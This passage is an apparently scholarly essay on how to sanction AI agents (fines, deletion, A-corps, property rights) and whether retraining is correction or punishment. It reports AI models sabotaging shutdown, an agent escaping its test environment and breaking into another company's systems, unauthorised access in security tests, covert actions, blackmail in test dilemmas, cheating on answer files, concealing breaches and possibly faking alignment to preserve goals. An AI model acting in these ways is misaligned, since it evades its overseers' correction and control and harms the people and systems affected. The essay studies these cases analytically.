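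| Sanction | Loss when the authorities catch it | Average loss per breach | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 600, paid in full | 600 | 120 | −20 |
| Fine of 600, assets of 300 | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| Deletion, no replacement | 600 | 120 | −20 |
| Deletion, replacement costs 10 | 10 | 2 | 98 |
| Deletion, free replacement | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Better policing doesn't help in the last case. Even if the authorities caught every breach, the agent would still gain 100 each time.

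These figures assume that the agent wants the work done and doesn't mind which copy does it. A copy that wanted to do the work itself would lose everything by being deleted. There is a little evidence that this difference matters to some models. In tests that Palisade Research published in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again once shut down. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, take this to suggest that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the warning also made the shutdown sound more dramatic, and that alone might have changed the models' behaviour.

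An agent also has to take the threat into account. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. When the researchers penalised prices above the market average, collusion fell, and large penalties almost eliminated it. Those programs learned from penalties they had already received, which is closer to retraining than to deterrence. To be deterred, a released agent would have to avoid a penalty it had never experienced. Arbel and colleagues built a simulation in which language models change their decisions as the expected legal costs change. It shows that models can respond to these costs when told about them, but an agent focused on a task might never estimate its chance of being caught.

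### Finding the agent to sanction

Suppose an AI agent defrauds a pensioner. The bank could close the account the agent used, but Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a user can open another. The developer could instead withdraw the model, but that would affect every other copy, including the many that did nothing wrong. If those copies can't suffer, they may have no complaint, but the schools and hospitals that rely on them would have one. Withdrawing the model makes more sense if the tendency to commit fraud is built into it. That would be a precaution, like recalling a car with faulty brakes.

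Even a ban on a model may not keep it out of use. Idowu and colleagues imagine that a developer changes 1% of a banned "Model A" and releases it as "Model A.1", with a clean reputation. There is no agreed rule for how much a model must change before it counts as a different agent.

Some agents are hard to identify with any single model. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, while SOUL.md and the agent's notes gave it a continuing character. Banning the agent by name would work only until the operator gave the same files a new name.

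Krook also says that AI agents are psychopaths and impossible to punish because they feel no guilt or shame. Their lack of shame would be a reason not to rely on shaming them. But a person who feels no shame may still avoid a crime because he doesn't want to lose his house, and an agent without guilt could likewise avoid an offence because a fine would set back its goals.

Arbel and colleagues use a story about identical twins to explain what a sanction should target. Whenever Anna or Betty does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the authorities must learn to tell them apart. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will then gladly confess to Betty's crimes and go to prison while Betty carries on, so the authorities must punish both twins to deter them.

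If copies of an artificial agent share a goal, a sanction meant to deter them must affect the resources they all use to pursue it. If each copy has its own goal, the sanction must reach the one that did wrong. The right target therefore depends on the copies' goals, which investigators may be unable to discover.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues think the law can avoid answering that question. In their main example, set in 2030, an AI assistant offers to speed up a slow home internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out some cheap open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one approved the connection.

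One proposal would create a new legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which identified people would own but AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. One AI manager would hold a secret digital key to the A-corp and could issue limited permissions to other systems, such as letting one copy inspect the network settings and another spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses would check these permissions against a public register. The law would treat any action taken with valid permission as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp would remain liable even if the copy that acted had since disappeared.

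This would make it possible to trace an action to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues also expect it to sort AI systems into groups with common goals. AI systems need money and computing power for almost anything they might want to do. A manager that gives broad permissions to a system with different goals may lose both, so it has reason to share control only with systems it trusts. Managers that choose badly will tend to bankrupt their A-corps, so the surviving A-corps should increasingly behave like single agents. A court could then fine an A-corp without knowing how many copies it contains, and starting another copy would not recover the money.

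The proposal addresses the problem of free replacement only if replacing the A-corp itself is expensive. Otherwise, an owner could let one A-corp go bankrupt and start another. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding costs to discourage this. They also favour limited liability, which normally protects the owner's other property, but courts could set that protection aside if the owner had underfunded the A-corp. These safeguards matter because an A-corp with assets of 300 is no easier to deter than any other agent with 300 to lose.

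A-corps would also work less well against an AI manager whose goals differed from the company's. A manager that secretly wanted to copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control might willingly bankrupt the A-corp to do so. Arbel and colleagues answer that an escaped copy could do little without money for computing power, and that sellers would rather deal with a registered A-corp they can sue. But some sellers prefer customers who leave no records. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, and think the law should eventually require AI agents to register and businesses to check their registration. Krook thinks gaps would remain even then, and favors keeping users liable as well.

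### Giving AI systems something to lose

An A-corp's assets formally belong to the company, but its human owners can withdraw them. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) report an argument that AI systems should have legal rights to property themselves. It comes from Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three writers who proposed A-corps. They argue that a court cannot threaten to take property from an AI system that has none. If the system owned property, the threat of losing it could restrain the system, much as it restrains companies and people.

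Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, and they don't think sanctioning an AI system requires a theory of what it really is. A society could make an AI system open to lawsuits and fines without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The case they find hardest is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies, leaving no owner to sue if it then causes harm.

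Leibo and colleagues find a precedent in maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it and pay, the court can sell it and compensate the victim. Another precedent is the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave owner let a slave use for business and that limited how much the owner could owe. They suggest a digital version, in which an AI agent would need money or insurance set aside before it could trade.

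These precedents support compensation better than deterrence. The risk that a court will sell a ship may lead its owner to hire a better captain, but it can't deter the ship itself. Similarly, a fund attached to an ownerless AI agent would compensate the agent's victims even if the agent had no interest in keeping the money. The fund would deter the agent only if losing it would affect something the agent was trying to do. This is plausible for an agent that must pay for its own servers, since it can't do anything once the money runs out.

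Leibo and colleagues recognise that copying could defeat their scheme too. They compare it to closing an indebted company and opening a "phoenix company" in its place. One remedy is to record which agent created which, so that copies of a sanctioned agent inherit its reputation. Another is to put every new agent from a sanctioned operator on probation. Both make replacing a sanctioned agent more expensive, which is necessary according to the calculation above.

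### Threats that make agents harder to control

A sanction also gives its target a reason to avoid detection. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that most AI systems in use have no lasting preferences about their own future. Developers could try to build in such preferences so that penalties would work, but he warns that an agent that wanted to preserve itself might resist shutdown or hide its faults.

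The agent in the earlier example gains 100 from a breach and loses 600 when the authorities catch it. If they catch it one time in five, its average loss is 120, so the breach isn't worthwhile. If it can conceal the breach well enough that they catch it only one time in twenty, its average loss falls to 30, and the breach is profitable again if concealment costs less than 70. Raising the fine would make a breach without concealment less attractive, but it would also make concealment more valuable.

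Arbel and colleagues could reply that nobody needs to give AI systems a wish to survive, because an agent with any goal already has a reason to keep the resources it uses to pursue that goal. But the agent would also have a reason to hide evidence that could make it lose those resources. Arbel and colleagues think a reliable way to earn and spend money lawfully would make going rogue less attractive, which is plausible as long as legal authorities can catch and punish agents that go rogue.

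DeBardeleben prefers controls that don't depend on what the agent wants. In July 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days. According to DeBardeleben, it was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it, and the containment around it had failed. The threat of a fine would have helped only if the agent had weighed it against success in the test. DeBardeleben recommends that the system proposing an action should never be the only one to approve it and check it afterwards, a safeguard that can stop even an agent with nothing to lose.

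Even if fines work as intended, giving AI systems property and legal standing could let them control much of the economy as successful A-corps accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could keep A-corps out of critical industries, tax them and share out the proceeds. This relies on people keeping political control as they lose economic power, but wealthy companies already influence the rules that apply to them. A limited form of personhood also might not stay limited. Leibo and colleagues note that people's attachment to AI companions may lead them to demand legal rights for AI systems. Such demands might be harder to refuse if the law already treated some systems as persons.

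Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, adds that it may be impossible to disable agents more capable than people, and that their motives may differ so much from ours that familiar threats don't deter them. As an alternative, he turns to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view. Someone who takes this view judges her own conduct by the law instead of treating it only as a guide to when she might be punished, so she stops at a red light even on an empty road. An agent with this attitude would obey even when the chance of getting caught was one in a thousand, and might respect a law's purpose where its wording left a loophole.

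Kolt admits that building such an agent would be difficult, because AI agents often find ways to pass a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. An agent could learn to look law-abiding while still weighing the chance of being punished. But an agent that really treated the law as binding would be safer and a better target of reproach, because being told that it had broken a rule would give it a reason to change even without a penalty.

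## Retraining as correction, treatment or punishment

When an AI agent does something seriously wrong, its developer usually looks for a technical fix, not a penalty. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. People reproach one another for both faults, but Anthropic presented them as alignment problems to investigate and repair. This is what Strawson called the objective attitude, and he listed training among its forms.

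Nobody objects to taking this attitude towards a faulty machine, but some philosophers think it insults a person who has done wrong, even when it is kinder than punishment.

### Treating people instead of punishing them

In *Persons and Punishment* (1968), Herbert Morris compared a society that punishes wrongdoers with one that treats all wrongdoing as a symptom of illness. Suppose a woman in the second society embezzles money from her employer. Doctors keep her until they think she is cured, which could take a week or twenty years, however much she stole. They could have detained her before she stole anything if tests had shown that she was likely to. When they release her, nobody thinks she has made up for the theft, because nobody thought she had to. Morris argued that people have a right to be punished rather than treated as ill. He derived it from a more basic right to be treated as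 a person, whose choices help determine what happens to her.

Jean Hampton and Antony Duff later argued that punishment should address the wrongdoer's understanding. In *The Moral Education Theory of Punishment* (1984), Hampton contrasts a person with an animal behind an electric fence. The animal learns only to keep away, whereas a person can learn that there is a moral reason for the barrier. Duff, in *Trials and Punishments* (1986), describes punishment as a way of communicating censure in the hope that the wrongdoer will repent. Both think the wrongdoer must remain free to reject the message. On their view, a drug that made every offender law-abiding would therefore be no substitute for punishment, even if it prevented more crime.

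Retraining has several features that Morris objected to. Developers can retrain a model for what it does in a test, before it has hurt anyone. The amount of training depends on how hard a tendency is to remove, so a trivial fault may need more training than a serious one. But Morris's argument applies only to agents that can guide their choices by reasons. Teaching a dog to sit does not insult it, and neither does resetting a thermostat. Retraining an AI system could be an insult only if the system has something like the capacity that Wallace requires of a fit target.

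### What each kind of correction changes

Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant that it was wrong to delete a failing test. Her criticism becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the rest of the conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, or parameters, which Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* as the strengths of the connections between digital neurons. If the assistant saves a note about the criticism, the note can influence later conversations too, but the weights stay the same. Retraining changes the weights, and so changes how the model responds to any input.

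| Correction | What it alters | What it reaches | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism in a conversation | The text the model is working from | The copy in that conversation | At most until the conversation ends |
| Stored note | The text that later conversations start from | Any copy that loads the note | Until someone deletes or overwrites it |
| Change to the weights | The model's dispositions | Every copy of the new version | Until further training weakens it |

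When the programmer criticizes the assistant, it assesses her criticism using the dispositions it already has, and it can disagree. Retraining changes those dispositions, so it changes how the assistant assesses criticism as well as how it behaves.

A criticism can also move from one row of the table to another, because developers train new models partly on text from the web and from earlier models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers aim for in today's models will strongly influence future ones. Shambaugh's public rebuke of MJ Rathbun could affect a later model's weights through training, even if no agent ever read it and agreed.

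Altehenger and Menges describe two ways blame could produce a lasting change in an AI system. In one, the system registers complaints and alerts a human supervisor, who decides whether they are justified and, if so, alters the system's priorities. In the other, developers train the system on many examples of blame, and it then updates itself when people blame it.

If a supervisor changes the system in response to a complaint, only the supervisor has to understand the complaint, and the system itself could be very simple. A system that updates itself has to recognise blame, which makes it more like a person who learns from a reproach. But it might learn only to avoid whatever makes people angry, and then unfair complaints would change it as much as fair ones. The machine guilt that Cogley proposes in The Gradient is more demanding, because it requires the system to represent its act as wrong.

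Later research casts doubt on Altehenger and Menges's hope that machines would be free of anything like weakness of will. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained two models to read and reason about written rules against covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

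The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* adds that the trained models sometimes cited the rules correctly but acted covertly anyway. This resembles the weak-willed drinker who judges that she should stop but has another drink. The post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* similarly distinguishes a model's ability to explain an act's consequences from the weight it gives this knowledge when it acts.

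The same experiment suggests that changes to the weights can be less durable than they seem. Covert actions increased again after the researchers trained a model further for performance alone. In another test, they gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Safety training suppressed the goal, but prompts designed to provoke the sabotage could bring it back.

### Does retraining bypass the agent's reasons?

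Retraining arguably isn't a form of reproach, because an agent can weigh a reproach and reject it, whereas retraining changes the agent whether or not it accepts any reason. Blame could still motivate retraining. An engineer might retrain a model out of resentment at its dishonesty, but the retraining itself would still not be addressed to the model.

Some training material does include reasons, however. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could achieve a goal or avoid being shut down through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about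 3%.

They then trained on examples in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, which brought the rate down to about 1%. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step the rate was 19%. Training on dilemmas the AI itself faced could match the 1% rate, but it took about 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

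In Hampton's terms, the first set of examples worked like the fence, and the advice seems to have taught something closer to the reason for it. This makes it harder to dismiss all retraining as conditioning. But a lesson can contain reasons and still change the learner without the learner assessing them. Kutasov and colleagues' models could not object to the advice, since training made them more likely to produce text like it. If the examples had contained eloquent defences of blackmail, training would presumably have taught those instead. Researchers have also found that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, so the fact that a lesson carries over widely doesn't show that it is a good one.

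A hypnotist might give a liar a full understanding of why lying is wrong, and an aversion to it. The treatment bypasses the man's judgement, but afterwards he is better at recognising reasons to tell the truth, even in situations the hypnotist never mentioned. Retraining on explanations may be like this. The training would then belong to the objective attitude, even though it produced an agent that people could more sensibly reproach. Upbringing partly works this way too, though a child can argue back long before her upbringing is complete.

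Another new method changes how a model reasons without explaining why it should. Booth reports that the company Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to look almost every time. Goodfire instead used a small detector to find signs of cheating in a model's internal activity, and penalised those signs. Goodfire says this greatly reduces cheating, though it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. The method may be very useful, but penalising a thought is less like reproach than explaining what is wrong with it would be.

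In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cautions that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, whereas someone who understood why blackmail is wrong would apply the lesson whatever name he was given. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they believed themselves. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why their methods work, and don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating.

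### When a model expects to be retrained

In tests at Apollo Research, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training. Højmark and Newman (2026) report the behavior in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Their best guess is that it developed from reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning.

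Retraining looks more like a sanction when an agent can foresee it, because the agent might then try to avoid it. Retraining also often follows from what a model did, as a sanction does. Whether it is also a burden depends on what the model wants. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. If it doesn't want to become an agent that cheats, training that removes a tendency to cheat gives it what it wants, much as therapy does for a man who has asked for help with his temper.

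Retraining would be a setback for a model with a goal that the training would remove. Such a model would also have a reason to fake good behaviour during training, so that its goal survived and it could pursue the goal after release. Højmark and Newman warn that reasoning like GLM-5.3's could preserve bad goals in this way. So the models for which retraining is most like a sanction may also be the hardest to correct by retraining.

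Retraining also differs from a fine because, if it works, it removes the goal that made retraining unwelcome. A driver who pays a speeding fine may still want to drive fast, but now has a reason not to. People who punish someone normally mean the punishment to be unwelcome, whereas a developer would be just as satisfied if the model were glad to change. So even when retraining sets back a model's goals, it is usually closer to compulsory treatment than to punishment.

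### Answering for the earlier act

Suppose the developer retrains the coding assistant so that it no longer deletes tests. A programmer who lost a week's work because of the old version might still want to complain to the new one. A comparable case is a man who stole for years and became honest only after brain surgery. He is no longer dishonest, but he did steal, and his victims can ask him to admit it and return what he took. If he replied that the surgery had already dealt with the thefts, that reply would give them a further reason to complain.

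The comparison works only if the retrained assistant is the same agent as the one that deleted the test. The existence of copies already makes this hard to settle, but retraining that changes one tendency leaves most of a model's knowledge and character intact, which favours treating it as the same agent. The retrained assistant usually won't remember the incident and will have to rely on records, like someone who learns from a police report what he did while drunk. He can acknowledge what he did and pay for the damage, but he can't say from memory why he did it. The assistant could likewise admit the deletion and restore the test, but it would have to reconstruct its reasons.

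If retraining has only suppressed the tendency, as with the hidden goal of sabotage, the current model may also be open to criticism.

Retraining can restore trust even if the assistant never acknowledges that it did wrong. If tests show that the new version no longer deletes anything, the programmer can rely on it again, as she would on a repaired drill. But if Scanlon and Hieronymi are right that forgiveness requires the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong, successful retraining gives her no reason to forgive the assistant.

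In Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to care about the consequences of its mistakes, take ownership of them and try to learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or harsh self-punishment. This treats Claude as a participant who can take responsibility, and it fits the view that uptake needs acknowledgement more than pain. But Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about the constitution, so when Claude owns up to a fault, it may be doing so because of training. That doesn't make the apology insincere, since parents also train their children to apologise, but it does make the words weak evidence of acknowledgement. Claude repairing the damage or pointing out that an accusation is false would be stronger evidence.

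### Could retraining wrong a model?

In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims consider safety measures such as constraining, deceiving, monitoring and altering AI systems, all of which would raise serious moral questions if done to humans. They conclude that protecting people from AI systems is in moderately strong tension with protecting AI systems that might have welfare.

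A model's welfare would not by itself make retraining it wrong. A dog has welfare, and an owner who gently trains it not to bite does it no wrong. If a model could suffer and training hurt it, the developer would have a reason to find a gentler method, but not necessarily to leave a dangerous tendency alone. Morris's objection applies even to painless treatment, but only to agents that can respond to reasons. The stronger the evidence that a model can understand a reproach and act on it, the more a developer needs to justify changing the model's values without addressing the model itself.

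Developers will often have a good justification for retraining a model. Many people accept compulsory treatment for someone who is dangerous and won't listen to argument, and a model with millions of users could do far more harm than one person. The developer could still tell the model what it plans to change and why, and consider any objections. The model's agreement would count for little if the developer had trained it to agree. Its satisfaction afterwards would also count for little, since brainwashed people may be satisfied too. An objection could be more informative, because it might reveal that the planned change would damage something worth keeping.

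Keeping the old weights would at least make retraining reversible, and so less like irreversible surgery. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, although it is unclear what good this does a model if nobody runs it.

In December 2026, the Center for AI Safety proposed "neutralization", which would remove any grounds for claiming that AI systems might deserve rights. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, objects that trying to engineer away the relevant attributes would harm both capabilities and alignment and create an adversarial situation. Building a system that never had feelings or the capacity to respond to moral reasons might wrong nobody. But removing those capacities from a system that already had them would be like responding to a theft by making the thief unable to understand what theft is, and would be much harder to justify than correcting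 a fault.
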